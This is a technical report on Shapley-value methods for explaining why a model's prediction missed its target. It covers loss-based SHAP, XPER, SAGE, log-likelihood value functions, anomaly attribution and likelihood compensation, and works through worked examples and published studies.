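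A feature can have a positive score without having done any harm. With a target of 1, the prediction is perfect, yet X₂ scores 1. If X₂ is added after X₁, it moves the prediction from 2 to 1 and lowers the squared error from 1 to 0. If it is added first, it moves the prediction from 0 to −1 and raises the squared error from 1 to 4. The average of these two changes in squared error, −1 and 3, is 1. A user who deleted X₂ because of its positive score would turn a perfect prediction into one that is off by 1.

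All three pairs of scores in the table are multiples of (2, −1). This happens with every additive model, meaning one that adds up a separate contribution from each feature. If X₁ and X₂ are such features, each moves the expected prediction by its ordinary score, whichever features are already known. On average over all orders, half of the other features' contributions are already in place when feature i arrives. Working this through gives

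score of feature i = φᵢ[f] × (average prediction + f(x) − 2y).

The marginal method requires only an additive model for this, while the conditional method also requires independent features. In case A, the bracket is 1 − 2y, which is −1, −9 and 7 for the three targets.

The bracket is the same for every feature, so the target cannot change the features' ranking by size or their shares of the total. It can only rescale the ordinary scores or reverse all their signs at once. The signs reverse when y crosses the midpoint between the average prediction and the actual one. At the midpoint, which is 0.5 in case A, all the scores are zero because the average and actual predictions miss the target by the same distance.

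With the expected loss, the proportions of the scores do depend on the target, but only slightly when the error is large. In case A, the expected loss adds (−4, −1) to the scores in the table, because learning X₁ reduces the variance of the filled-in predictions by 4 and learning X₂ reduces it by 1. The scores become (−6, 0), (−22, 8) and (10, −8). As the deviation grows, the term with y becomes much larger than this fixed term. For a target of 50, the scores are (−202, 98), almost exactly 2 to −1 again. For any model, as the error becomes extreme, which is when people most want an explanation, the proportions approach those of the ordinary SHAP scores, provided that these are not all zero.

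### Absolute error and log loss

Squaring gives large errors extra weight, so an analyst might prefer the absolute error, |f(x) − y|, but its scores can depend even less on y. If y lies above the expected prediction of every coalition, the absolute error of each expected prediction is y minus that prediction. The theorem then applies again, and the scores are the ordinary ones with their signs reversed.

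In case A the coalitions' expected predictions are 0, 2, −1 and 1. Any target above 2 gives the scores (−2, 1), whether the model missed by 4 or by 4,000, and any target below −1 gives (2, −1). The scores vary with the target's exact value only between −1 and 2. For a target of 1, they are (−1, 0). The same is true of the expected absolute error when y lies above, or below, every filled-in prediction.

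The forecast for the house in Ontario was far too low, and Noorchenarboo and Grolinger labelled the features with negative SHAP scores "contributors". If the true consumption exceeds the expected forecast of every coalition, which is likely for such an unusual hour, explaining the absolute error would give positive scores of the same size to exactly those features. The new scores would therefore add no information to the labels.

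Log loss, the usual choice for classifiers, follows the pattern of squared error. Let p be the model's probability of class 1, and let y be 0 or 1. The loss can be written as

−log(1 − p) − y × log(p / (1 − p)).

The second logarithm is the log-odds of class 1, which SHAP software explains by default for many tree-based classifiers. By linearity, changing the label from 0 to 1 subtracts the log-odds scores from the loss-based scores.

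Explaining the log loss does improve on explaining the probability of the true class, which gave scores of the same size for a confident success and a confident failure. In the earlier example, where the average prediction was 0.3 and the prediction for the case was 0.9, log loss gives the failure more weight than the success. If the label is 1, the log loss of the expected prediction falls from 1.20 to 0.11, and the scores add up to −1.10. If the label is 0, the loss rises from 0.36 to 2.30, and the scores add up to 1.95.

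### Errors that the features cannot share

In case B the ordinary scores are (0, 0), so the term with y vanishes. With the loss of the expected prediction, every coalition's expected prediction is 0 and its squared error is y², so both features score 0. With the expected loss, the scores are (−4, −1). Neither result depends on the target, so the analyst sees the same explanation whether the model is exactly right or misses by 4 or by 40.

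The values −4 and −1 are the reductions in variance from knowing X₁ and X₂. A reader would likely take them to mean that both features improved this prediction, X₁ four times as much as X₂. This is true in the sense that a prediction made for a randomly chosen other case would have been worse on average, but it doesn't explain why this prediction missed the target.

Choosing a different loss would not help if the loss is computed from the expected prediction. A feature that never changes the expected prediction also never changes any loss computed from that prediction and y, so it is a null player in both the prediction game and the loss game.

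The same problem occurs in the sinusoidal benchmark, whose model is far from linear. At the input (½, 0), every coalition's expected prediction is 0, so the loss of the expected prediction gives Shapley values of (0, 0) for all three targets.

The expected squared error gives something else, but the target still has no influence. Apart from the constant y², each coalition's value is the average of the squared prediction:

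| Known features | Average squared prediction |
|---|---|
| none | 1 |
| x₁ only | 0 |
| x₂ only | 2 |
| both | 0 |

If x₁ is added first, it lowers the value by 1 and x₂ then changes nothing. If x₂ is added first, it raises the value by 1 and x₁ then lowers it by 2. The scores are (−1.5, 0.5) for targets of 1 and −1, and also for a target of 0, which the model predicts perfectly. They describe the spread of the filled-in predictions around zero. Setting x₁ to ½ eliminates this spread, while setting x₂ to 0 puts the second cosine at its peak and widens it. Replacing the deviation with the squared error therefore does not produce the pattern that Idé and Abe considered ideal.

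Explaining the squared error instead of the prediction therefore shows whether a feature moved the prediction toward or away from the target. It cannot assign any of the error to a feature that had no effect on the prediction, and a large error may well involve such features. For example, a sensor stuck at its average value leaves the prediction where it would have been without the sensor, and the model misses because the true reading was far from average. These limits apply when features affect the loss only through the prediction. They do not apply in the same way to a loss that also accounts for how uncertain the model is at a particular input.

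### Three years of hospital procedures

The best-known demonstration of loss-based scores deals with monitoring, where a change across many predictions matters more than any single one. *From Local Explanations to Global Understanding with Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, January 2020) introduced TreeExplainer, a program that quickly computes Shapley values for models built from decision trees, and also used it to explain a model's loss. The data were hospital records of 147,000 procedures with 2,185 features, and the model predicted how long each procedure would take. The researchers trained it on the first year of data, then ran it on the next three years as though the hospital were using it.

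Partway through the three years, the researchers deliberately swapped the labels of operating rooms 6 and 13, a typical error in software that feeds data to a model. The swap was not visible in the model's squared error, averaged over the nearest 1,000 procedures. However, a plot of the loss-based scores for the feature "in room 6" changed clearly when the labels were swapped.

Nobody had known about the other two problems. Soon after the simulated deployment began, the scores for general anaesthesia spiked. Lundberg and colleagues traced the spike to a temporary configuration problem in the electronic records, which had affected some of the procedures. The scores for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, rose gradually, and the trend was far too strong to be chance (p = 5.4 × 10⁻¹⁹). This feature lowered the loss in the training year and for a while afterwards, but it became less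 useful and eventually made the predictions worse. The cause was a real change at the hospital, where new technology and staffing had altered how long it took to treat the condition by ablation, which destroys small areas of heart tissue.

This is good evidence that loss-based scores can locate a fault that does not show in the overall loss. Two of the three problems were real, and the investigators found a cause for each. But a hospital using this method would have to watch 2,185 plots and decide which jumps to investigate.

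The experiment does not show that the scores for a single badly predicted procedure would reveal why the prediction was bad, and a calculation on the running example suggests why they might not. The calculation uses many cases with the input from case A, (1, −1). The model is correct, so the target is 1 plus noise. With the loss of the expected prediction, the score of X₁ is 2(1 − 2y), which equals −2 − 4 × noise. On average, X₁ lowers the loss by 2, but the standard deviation of its score is 4. In 31% of individual cases the score is positive, so X₁ seems to have made the prediction worse. Averaging over 1,000 cases shrinks the standard deviation to 0.13, and a faulty feature would then stand out.

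TreeExplainer's loss-based scores are also approximations, although its ordinary scores can be exact. Lundberg and colleagues explain that there is no simple, exact way to adjust Shapley values for a non-linear transformation of the model's output, such as a loss. For each background case (they used 200), their method rescales the ordinary scores to add up to the difference in loss between that case and the one being explained. For squared error, the rescaling factor is f(x) + f(x′) − 2y, where x′ is the background case. This is the bracket from the additive formula with f(x′) in place of the average prediction, so the method is exact for squared error if the model is additive. For other models, it assumes that a feature's share of the difference in loss equals its share of the difference in prediction, which may make the loss-based scores resemble the ordinary ones more closely than exact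 calculation would.

### Credit scoring with XPER

*Measuring the Driving Forces of Predictive Performance* (Hué, Hurlin and colleagues, 2023) introduces a similar method, XPER (eXplainable PERformance), for banks that need to know why a credit model performs well or badly. XPER can divide any performance measure that is an average over individual cases among the features, and it produces scores both for the whole dataset and for each person. It averages over the unknown features after computing performance, so for squared error it corresponds to the expected loss with the sign reversed. A positive score means the feature improved performance.

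Hué and colleagues ask whether these scores merely repeat what SHAP provides. They answer with a model that has one feature and an average prediction of zero. If performance is minus the squared error, the feature's XPER score is

2 × (y − f(x)) × φ + φ² + V,

where φ is its SHAP score and V is the variance of the model's predictions. A positive XPER score can therefore go with a positive or a negative SHAP score, and a large SHAP score need not mean a large effect on performance. Hué and colleagues conclude that the two methods provide different information.

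They are right that the scores differ, but their formula also shows the limit derived above. The error y − f(x) appears only multiplied by the SHAP score φ, so when φ is zero, the XPER score is V, whatever the error. In their formula for linear models with many features, y likewise appears only in the product of 2y and the SHAP score. They remark that a feature contributes less to performance the closer its value is to the feature's mean. In case B, both features are exactly at their means, but their scores before scaling are 4 and 1 because the variance term remains.

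One of the XPER simulations includes a failed prediction. The simulation generated 1,000 cases with a yes-or-no outcome that depended on two features and noise, while a third feature had no influence. It fitted a model to 700 cases and tested it on the other 300. The performance measure was the AUC, the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. For the last test case, the model predicted a positive outcome with a probability of 76%, but the outcome was negative. The case contributed 0.25 to the AUC, against a benchmark of 0.50. XPER assigned −0.12 to each of the two relevant features and almost nothing to the third.

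The two negative scores are correct in the sense that both features pushed the prediction towards the wrong answer. But the fitted coefficients, 0.49 and 0.52, were close to the true value of 0.5 for each. The model was right to raise the probability, and roughly a quarter of such cases have a negative outcome because of noise. Someone who read the scores as a diagnosis would look for a fault in two features that were working properly.

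The main application uses 7,440 car loans from an international bank, with ten features such as the amount borrowed, the price of the car and the borrower's time in the same job. Hué and colleagues sampled the data so that 20% of the borrowers had defaulted. They trained a tree-based model on 70% of the loans, and it reached an AUC of 0.75 on the rest. According to XPER, the amount borrowed accounted for about 40% of the margin over guessing and job tenure for another 18%. The amount borrowed made up only about 28% of the SHAP total, while the price of the car had more than twice its XPER share. Part of the disagreement may arise because Hué and colleagues averaged the absolute values of the SHAP scores, so positive and negative effects could not cancel, whereas XPER scores keep their signs.

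They then used the individual XPER scores to improve the model. They split the training borrowers into two groups, putting borrowers with similar scores together, and trained a separate model for each. On the test borrowers, the AUC rose from 0.752 to 0.912, and the share of defaulters the bank would have caught rose from 24% to 64%. Grouping borrowers by their features instead gave an AUC of 0.744, no better than a single model.

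This gain may be overstated. An individual XPER score depends on whether the borrower defaulted, so grouping borrowers by their scores partly sorts them by outcome. The default rate was 52% in one group and 13% in the other. A bank deciding on a loan does not yet know the outcome, so the result is useful for lending only if the bank can assign a new applicant to the right group without it. If the test borrowers were grouped using their actual outcomes, part of the improvement comes from information that no lender would have.

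### SAGE and averages over a dataset

*Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) introduces SAGE (Shapley additive global importance), the standard method for a whole dataset. For each case, SAGE subtracts the loss of the expected prediction given the known features from the loss of the average prediction. For case A, the resulting scores are those in the table with their signs reversed. By linearity, a feature's SAGE value is the average of its scores over all cases.

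In the running example, a model without features has a mean squared error of 6, the variance of Y. With both features, the error falls to 1, the variance of the noise. SAGE divides the reduction of 5 into 4 for X₁ and 1 for X₂. XPER, applied to the same squared error, gives 8 and 2 because its benchmark is the error of a prediction made for an unrelated case, which is 11 on average, whereas SAGE uses the error of the average prediction. Using the expected loss instead of the loss of the expected prediction thus doubles every score here, so a reader comparing results from two programs has to know which one each program uses. The formula for SAGE in the survey by Sarpong and Commey applies the loss to individual filled-in inputs, which corresponds to the expected loss and not to the definition that Covert and colleagues gave.

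The dispute over conditional and marginal value functions also applies to SAGE. Covert and colleagues define SAGE with the conditional method, which can credit a feature that the model ignores, and they consider this desirable in some cases. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) counts it as a failing, since the credit may come only from a correlation with a feature that matters. In practice, Covert and colleagues fill in unknown features with the marginal method, which ties the scores more closely to how the model works. *iSAGE* (2023) provides a version that updates the scores as new cases come in, as they do in the hospital.

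Averaging makes SAGE stable because the noise in individual targets largely cancels, but it also makes SAGE of little use for explaining a single failed prediction. Case B enters the average as (0, 0), just as it would if the target had been 0 and the model had made no error.

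## What changes when the value function comes from a probability model of the data?

In case B, where both features are at their means, explaining the squared error gave the same scores for every target. Squared error depends only on the distance between the target and a prediction. A probability model also describes how widely outcomes spread around the prediction, and this spread usually shrinks as more features become known. An error of 4 is ordinary if outcomes have a standard deviation of 4, but very rare if they have a standard deviation of 1.

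A generative value function comes from a probability model of the inputs and the target. It can measure how probable the observed target was, or use the target to fill in the unknown features. A related approach searches near the case for less anomalous values of the unknown features.

### The log-likelihood of the observed target

The most direct choice is the log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability density of the observed target given the known features:

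v(S) = ln p(y | x_S).

The scores then add up to ln p(y | x) − ln p(y), which compares the outcome's probability when all the features are known with its probability when none are. *Explaining by Removing* (2020), a study of methods that explain models by withholding features, interprets this value function as how much less surprising y becomes once the features in S are known. A positive score means that the feature made the outcome less surprising, and a negative score means the opposite.

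If the density is Gaussian with mean m_S and variance σ_S², then

ln p(y | x_S) = −½ ln(2πσ_S²) − (y − m_S)² / (2σ_S²).

If the variance is the same for every coalition, the first term is a constant and drops out. The second is the squared error of the expected prediction divided by −2σ², so the scores are the squared-error scores multiplied by −1/(2σ²). In case A, with a target of 5 and a variance of 1, the scores change from (−18, 9) to (9, −4.5). In case B they remain (0, 0). Any real improvement must come from letting the variance depend on which features are known.

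In the running example, the variance of Y falls from 6 when neither feature is known to 1 when both are known. The expected outcome is 0 for every coalition, so only the variance changes. The calculation for case B is new to this report.

| Known features | Variance of Y | ln p(y) for y = 4 | ln p(y) for y = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 6 | −3.15 | −1.81 |
| X₁ only | 2 | −5.27 | −1.27 |
| X₂ only | 5 | −3.32 | −1.72 |
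| both | 1 | −8.92 | −0.92 |

For y = 4, adding X₁ lowers the log-likelihood by 2.12 if it is added first and by 5.60 if it is added second, so its score is the average, −3.86. The score of X₂ is −1.91. For y = 0, the scores are 0.68 for X₁ and 0.22 for X₂.

If we knew nothing about a case, an outcome of 4 would not be very surprising, since a high X₁ could easily have produced it. Learning that X₁ is 0 rules out the most likely reason for a high outcome, and learning that X₂ is 0 rules out another. Together, these two facts lower the density of the outcome by a factor of about 320, with X₁ contributing a factor of 47 and X₂ a factor of 7. When the outcome is 0, the same two facts raise its density, because average features go with an average outcome.

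These scores depend on the target in a case where the squared-error scores could not. However, they are the same for y = 4 and y = −4, because they depend only on the square of the target here. They also attribute to X₁ and X₂ an outcome that the noise produced, because the noise is not a player and so cannot receive a score.

### Averaging before or after the logarithm

Most probabilistic models give p(y | x) only for a complete input x. To estimate log p(y | x_S), where x_S contains only the known features, an analyst can sample the unknown features many times from their conditional distribution given x_S, average the resulting densities, and take the logarithm of the average.

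Taking the logarithm before averaging loses the benefit. The average of the logarithms, E[ln p(y | x_S, X_rest)], is an expected loss like those used by XPER. With constant noise variance, it is the expected squared error rescaled. In case B it gives (2, 0.5) for every target, so an analyst who passes the full model's log-likelihood to standard SHAP software will get scores that look probabilistic but don't depend on the prediction's deviation from the target.

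Using a probability model of the data matters less for classifiers than for regression, where the usual model returns a single number without any spread. If a classifier's probabilities are accurate and the conditional method fills in the unknown features, the average predicted probability of the true class already equals p(y | x_S). Explaining the log loss of the expected prediction then gives the same attributions as explaining the log-likelihood, with the signs reversed.

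The spread of the target can depend on a feature. In an example from *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty with Information Theoretic Shapley Values* (Watson, O'Hara and colleagues, 2023), Y has mean X and standard deviation Z. The best prediction is X, so ordinary SHAP scores for it give Z a score of zero, although Z determines whether an error of a given size is unusual. Using the log-likelihood as the value function gives Z a score that depends on the outcome.

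Watson and colleagues mostly use value functions that don't require the outcome, which is useful when labels arrive late, as in online advertising. Their entropy measure averages the log-likelihood over the outcomes that the known features allow, so it doesn't use the target of the case under investigation. In case B, their information-gain scores are (0.68, 0.22) whether the target y is 0, 4 or 40.

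In *A Hierarchy of Entropy-Shapley Games for Multivariate Predictive Uncertainty*, Koenen, Battistin and colleagues (2026) extend this approach to forecasts of several time steps. They regard estimating p(y | x_S) as intractable, so they compute the entropy for each complete input and average the results. In the running example the noise has the same spread at every input, so all their scores would be zero. Their method explains why a forecast is more uncertain than usual but does not explain its deviation from the target.

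### Filling in the features with the target known

A different approach keeps the prediction as the quantity to explain but uses the target when filling in the unknown features:

v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S, Y = y].

This is the exception to the deviation-insensitivity theorem noted earlier. The analyst adds the target to the data as an extra column and treats it as known in every coalition, including the empty one. The analyst then takes values for the unknown features from past cases, real or simulated, that had the same outcome and the same values for the known features.

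In case B with y = 4, the steps are as follows:

- With no features known, the expected prediction is 5/6 × 4 = 3.33, because the features account for 5/6 of the variance of Y.
- With X₁ = 0 known, only X₂ and the noise can have produced the 4. They have equal variances, so each probably contributed half, and the expected prediction is 2.
- With X₂ = 0 known, 2X₁ accounts for 4/5 of the remaining variance, and the expected prediction is 3.2.
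- With both known, the prediction is 0.

The scores are −2.27 for X₁ and −1.07 for X₂. Given the outcome, one would expect a prediction of about 3.33, but the actual feature values give a prediction of 0. X₁ accounts for roughly two-thirds of the shortfall because it normally has more influence on the outcome. For y = 0, both scores are zero because one would expect average features given an average outcome, and the features were average.

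The attributions total −3.33, which is smaller in magnitude than the deviation of −4. The remaining −0.67 belongs to no feature because, before any feature is known, noise probably accounts for 0.67 of an outcome of 4. The method therefore divides the difference between the actual prediction and the prediction one would expect from the target alone.

Unlike the log-likelihood scores, these scores change sign when the target is −4 instead of 4. If the model is correct and the noise is Gaussian with constant variance σ², each target-conditioned score equals σ² times the slope of the log-likelihood score with respect to y. This is because the slope of ln p(y | x_S) is (E[f(X) | x_S, y] − y)/σ², and the −y cancels as it did in the theorem. In case B, the log-likelihood score of X₁ is 0.68 − 0.283y², which has a slope of −2.27 at y = 4.

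Case A shows what the probability model adds when the features are not at their means. The prediction is 1, and the squared-error scores from the expected prediction were always a multiple of (2, −1).

| Target y | Deviation | Log-likelihood scores | Target-conditioned scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | (0.79, 0.19) | (0.53, −0.37) |
| 5 | −4 | (−1.61, −3.41) | (−1.73, −1.43) |
| −3 | 4 | (−5.87, −0.48) | (2.80, 0.70) |

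The ranking of the log-likelihood scores now depends on the target. When the prediction is too low, X₂, whose value of −1 lowered the prediction, has the larger score. When the prediction is too high, X₁, whose value of 1 raised it, has by far the larger score. Both features also receive positive scores when the prediction is perfect, whereas X₂ counted as harmful under the squared error.

The target-conditioned scores are not zero for the perfect prediction. Given only that the target is 1, the expected prediction is 0.83, so the feature scores must add up to the remaining 0.17. Neither method guarantees scores of zero when the model is exactly right.

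### Reconstruction errors under probabilistic PCA

Probability models have been used more widely in Shapley explanations for anomaly detection, although the anomaly scores there usually have no separate target. The detector learns from normal cases and returns a score e(x) that is large when the input itself looks abnormal.

*Shapley Values of Reconstruction Errors of PCA for Explaining Anomaly Detection* (Takeishi, 2019) uses principal component analysis (PCA), which compresses the features into a few combinations and reconstructs them from those. The anomaly score is the sum of the squared differences between the features and their reconstructions. A fault in one feature can spoil the reconstruction of another, so the feature with the largest difference may not be the faulty one.

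Takeishi therefore splits the whole reconstruction error among the features. The value function is the expected error given the known features, E[e(X) | X_S = x_S], divided by the number of features. Probabilistic PCA treats the features as jointly Gaussian, so the distribution of the unknown features given the known ones has an exact formula that accounts for correlations. Takeishi still samples the orders in which features become known.

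The main test used 11 features, such as price, weight and engine size, of cars and trucks released in 2004. Takeishi trained the model on 300 vehicles and kept 87 for testing. He ran one trial for each feature of each test vehicle, 957 in total, replacing the feature's value with its highest value in the test set. A second series used the lowest value instead.

| How often the altered feature ranked | Raw reconstruction errors | Shapley values |
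|---|---|---|
| first (highest value inserted) | 31.6% | 48.4% |
| in the top three (highest value inserted) | 60.5% | 80.1% |
| first (lowest value inserted) | 27.1% | 48.4% |
| in the top three (lowest value inserted) | 47.1% | 71.0% |

Random guessing would put the altered feature first in 9% of trials. The Shapley values did clearly better than the raw errors, but they still put the wrong feature first in more than half of the trials. Some trials were impossible to get right, because the vehicle already had the highest value and the alteration left it unchanged. Takeishi did not compare the method with marginal Shapley values, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the conditional distribution.

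On ten public outlier datasets, Takeishi measured only how closely the two kinds of score agreed, since nobody knew the true causes. The correlations ranged from 0.76 to 0.98. When they are that high, the extra computation may change the scores little.

### Replacing an absent feature with its least anomalous value

Takeishi and Kawahara later pointed out that conditional distributions from a model trained only on normal data may be unreliable for the abnormal inputs that someone wants to explain. *A Characteristic Function for Shapley-Value-Based Attribution of Anomaly Scores* (Takeishi and Kawahara, 2020) replaces the average with a minimum. ("Characteristic function" is the game theorists' term for a value function.) The results below are from the version published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2023.

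The method defines v(S) as the lowest anomaly score that can be reached by changing the features outside S, within a neighbourhood of the case, while holding those in S at their observed values. If even this lowest score is high, the features in S must be responsible for the anomaly. The features' Shapley scores add up to e(x) minus the lowest anomaly score in the neighbourhood.

With the exact definition, no feature can have a negative score. Fixing one more feature leaves less freedom to lower the anomaly score, so v can only stay the same or rise. Takeishi had found the earlier method's negative values hard to interpret.

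The exact definition is slow to compute, so Takeishi and Kawahara simplify it in two ways. They replace the fixed neighbourhood with a penalty on distance from the original case. They also run the minimisation only with no features fixed and with each single feature fixed, then average those solutions to approximate the other coalitions. On a breast cancer dataset with nine features, this second simplification cut the time per case from 278–1,070 seconds to 7–18 seconds, and accuracy hardly changed. Minimising separately for every coalition was not feasible for datasets with many more features.

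They tested the method with four anomaly detectors on six datasets, which included medical records and network intrusions and had between 6 and 274 features. In the main experiment, they took normal cases, altered one feature, usually by one to two standard deviations, and recorded the reciprocal of that feature's rank, which is 1 if the feature comes first, ½ if second, and so on.

A further experiment used real anomalies. Since nobody knew which features were responsible for them, Takeishi and Kawahara trained a classifier to separate normal from anomalous cases and used the feature Kernel SHAP ranked highest for that classifier as the reference answer. The table gives each method's median result across all combinations of dataset and detector.

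| Method | Altered feature | Real anomalies |
|---|---|---|
| Takeishi and Kawahara's method | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| Kernel SHAP, similar normal cases as references | 0.72 | 0.39 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.69 | 0.38 |
| Local linear approximation | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| Kernel SHAP, general references | 0.36 | 0.39 |
| Size of the correction that lowers the anomaly score | 0.30 | 0.66 |

Most of the improvement over ordinary Kernel SHAP in the main experiment does not require the new value function. Using the eight most similar normal cases as references, instead of eight typical ones, doubled Kernel SHAP's median from 0.36 to 0.72. The remaining advantage comes from Lympho, a small dataset of yes-or-no features on which both versions of Kernel SHAP failed. Without Lympho, Takeishi and Kawahara's method and Kernel SHAP with similar cases both have medians of about 0.76.

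The results on real anomalies are weaker evidence, because the reference answer is itself a prediction-based Shapley explanation. They also varied widely. On Musk, a chemical dataset with 166 features, Takeishi and Kawahara's method scored at most 0.14, while ranking the features by the size of the correction scored about 0.64. Takeishi and Kawahara could not explain why, and they recommend using several methods together.

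*Conditional Attribution for Root Cause Analysis in Time-Series Anomaly Detection* by Mishra, Patil and colleagues (2026) also draws its replacements from similar normal cases. For each sensor, the method finds the three normal time windows in which the other sensors behaved most like they do in the window being explained. It replaces the sensor's readings with those from the three windows and records how far the anomaly score falls. It compares windows after compressing them with a neural network or another learned method.

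Mishra and colleagues tested the method on SWaT, a benchmark from a small water-treatment plant with 51 sensors and actuators, where researchers had staged attacks. With the neural-network summary, the three highest-ranked sensors included 54% of the true causes on average, compared with 39% for ShaTS, a Shapley method for time series, and 5.5% for Kernel SHAP. This supports the use of realistic replacements, but the new method does not compute Shapley values. It removes one sensor at a time from the complete set, so its scores need not add up to the anomaly score, and two sensors that can substitute for each other may both receive little credit. The comparison with Kernel SHAP therefore does not isolate the effect of the replacements, because the two methods also divide credit differently.

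### Adding a target to an anomaly score

These anomaly detectors test whether x is unusual. A prediction can fail even when x is ordinary, as in case B, so their methods apply to failed predictions only if the anomaly score includes the target and the target stays at its observed value in every coalition.

In case B, replacing the reconstruction error with the squared prediction error in Takeishi's averaging method still gives (−4, −1) for every target. The method also has to treat the target as known when it fills in the unknown features, which changes the scores for y = 4 to (8.89, 5.83). The search for similar normal windows by Mishra and colleagues would need the same addition.

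Takeishi and Kawahara's method also requires choosing an anomaly score. One candidate is −ln p(y | x), which in the running example is half the squared error plus a constant. If the features can move without limit, changing either one can make the prediction 4 and remove the error. Every coalition is then worth 0 except the full one, which is worth 8, so each feature scores 4. Equal scores seem wrong, because X₁ would have to move only 2 standard deviations to remove the error, while X₂ would have to move 4. Limiting each feature to a move of at most 1 standard deviation gives scores of 5 for X₁ and 2.5 for X₂, and a different limit would give different scores.

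The joint density avoids this arbitrary limit because, with −ln p(x, y) as the anomaly score, moving a feature to an improbable value itself adds to the score. The scores in case B are then (4.53, 2.13) for y = 4 and (0, 0) for y = 0, even without a neighbourhood. Apart from the sign, these are the parts of the log-likelihood scores that depend on y, so minimising and averaging give nearly the same explanation in this Gaussian example.

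With the joint density, however, unusual inputs also count as anomalies. In case A with a target of 1, the prediction is perfect, yet the scores are (0.38, 0.53) because both features are one standard deviation from their means. An analyst cannot tell from the scores alone whether the input was unusual or the prediction was wrong.

### The cost of a probability model

All these methods require more than the prediction function. *Explaining by Removing* reviews several ways to estimate what a subset of features implies about the rest or the outcome. Training a separate model for each subset should be the most accurate, but it soon becomes impractical as features are added. A single generative model can cover all the subsets, as can a prediction model trained with features removed at random, if the training succeeds.

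Recent research is making the distributions of unknown features easier to estimate. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) uses copulas, which describe the dependence between features separately from each feature's own distribution. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) uses large models for tabular data. Both methods explain the expected prediction given the known features, so their scores remain insensitive to the prediction's deviation from the target unless the analyst adds the target.

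Errors in the probability model directly change the scores, and failed predictions tend to occur where there is least data to correct those errors. Suppose an analyst in case B overestimates the standard deviation of the noise as 2 instead of 1. The prediction and the deviation stay the same, but the log-likelihood scores shrink from (−3.86, −1.91) to (−0.54, −0.17) because a miss of 4 is now two standard deviations instead of four.

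If the density comes from the data and not from the prediction model, the log-likelihood doesn't contain f. Suppose a faulty model ignores X₂ and predicts 2x₁. For x = (0, 3) and y = 3, it predicts 0 and misses by 3, but the outcome is entirely expected under the true density. The log-likelihood scores are (−0.07, 1.72), so X₂ made the outcome much less surprising. An analyst who notices that the model failed anyway has good reason to check how it uses X₂, but someone who reads large negative scores as signs of a fault would find nothing wrong. Scores based on the faulty model's own density would explain why the outcome was unlikely under that model, but they would also reflect its mistakes.

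Even with an accurate density, Shapley values can show which features make an outcome surprising without identifying which feature is faulty. In case B, the noise may have been 4, or the sensor for X₁ may have jammed at 0 when the true value was 2. The recorded input and target are the same either way, so any score computed from them with the same model is also the same. When sensors depend on one another, the scores can even point to the wrong sensor. Blum, Fang and Freytag (2025), in *On Using the Shapley Value for Anomaly Localization*, found two-sensor cases in which a Shapley test almost always identified the healthy sensor as faulty once the fault in the other was large enough.

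## Can the deviation be explained by the input change that would remove it?

Computing ln p(y | x_S) requires a model of how the features and the target vary together, and people who buy a prediction tool seldom have the data to build such a model. Idé and colleagues designed likelihood compensation (LC) for these users. LC keeps the observed target y fixed and searches for a small correction δ to the input x that brings the model's prediction at x + δ close to y. The score of feature i is δᵢ, the amount by which that feature would have to change.

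On a graph of the prediction against a single feature, LC measures the horizontal distance between the observed point and the model's curve instead of the vertical one. In his talk, Idé compares the correction to the "work" needed to bring the case back to normal.

### The objective

LC chooses the δ that minimises

[y − f(x + δ)]² / (2σ²) + (η/2) Σ δᵢ² + ν Σ |δᵢ|.

The first term is the negative log-likelihood of the target at the corrected input, apart from a constant, if the model's errors are Gaussian with variance σ². The other two terms penalise large corrections. (The LC papers write λ for η, but λ has another meaning in the method's Bayesian extension below.)

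Without the penalties, the problem usually has many solutions. In case B, where the prediction is 0 and the target is 4, every correction with 2δ₁ + δ₂ = 4 removes the deviation, including (2, 0), (0, 4) and (−10, 24). The squared (ridge) penalty tends to produce several moderate changes rather than one large change. The absolute (lasso) penalty sets small corrections to exactly zero, which shortens the explanation. Idé and colleagues use both because the lasso alone tends to pick one of several correlated features more or less at random.

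With σ² = 1, η = 1 and ν = 0, the squared error and the ridge penalty have equal weight, and the solution for case B is δ = (1.33, 0.67). This correction raises the prediction from 0 to 2 × 1.33 + 0.67 = 3.33. The remaining 0.67 of the deviation stays unexplained because a larger correction would increase the penalty more than it would reduce the squared error.

The figure of 3.33 is also the expected prediction given only that the target is 4. The two calculations agree because using the ridge penalty amounts to assuming that the corrected input is drawn from a standard normal distribution centred on x. In case B, x is the average input, so this is the true distribution of the features. For an unusual input, the penalty would be wrongly centred on that input instead of the average.

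If the model is linear and ν = 0, the solution has a simple form:

δᵢ = slopeᵢ × (y − f(x)) / (sum of squared slopes + ησ²).

Unlike the Shapley scores for squared error, LC can therefore give a nonzero score to a feature at its average value, as it does for both features in case B. It also gives every feature a score of zero when the prediction is exactly right. This holds for any model, because δ = 0 then makes all three terms of the objective zero.

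In a linear model, the formula multiplies every slope by the same deviation, so the target can change the size and sign of the scores but not their ranking. The scores in the running example are always in the ratio 2 to 1, the same as LIME's coefficients, and they depend on the input only through the deviation. Case A with a target of 5 has the same deviation as case B, so it gets the same correction. LC can show more than the slopes only if the model is curved or has interactions, or if the penalties remove some features.

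### The search for the correction

For most models there is no formula for δ, so LC finds it step by step.

1. Rescale the features to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Estimate σ² by averaging the squared deviations of other test cases, with more weight on those that resemble x.
2. Start with a random δ close to zero.
3. Estimate the slope of f at x + δ in the direction of each feature, by running the model on slightly altered inputs.
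4. Move δ along these slopes, in proportion to the deviation that remains and in inverse proportion to σ². Shrink δ slightly to account for the ridge penalty.
5. Move each δᵢ towards zero by a further fixed amount for the lasso penalty, and set it to zero if it would change sign.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5, with smaller and smaller moves, until δ settles.

The original version estimates the slopes as LIME does, from 1,000 random inputs near x + δ. In *Black-Box Anomaly Attribution*, Idé and Abe instead average the slopes from ten random changes to each feature. Both versions smooth out jumps in the model's output, so LC also works with decision trees, whose exact slope is zero almost everywhere. On the Boston house-price data, LC took several seconds for a case where computing exact Shapley values took about an hour.

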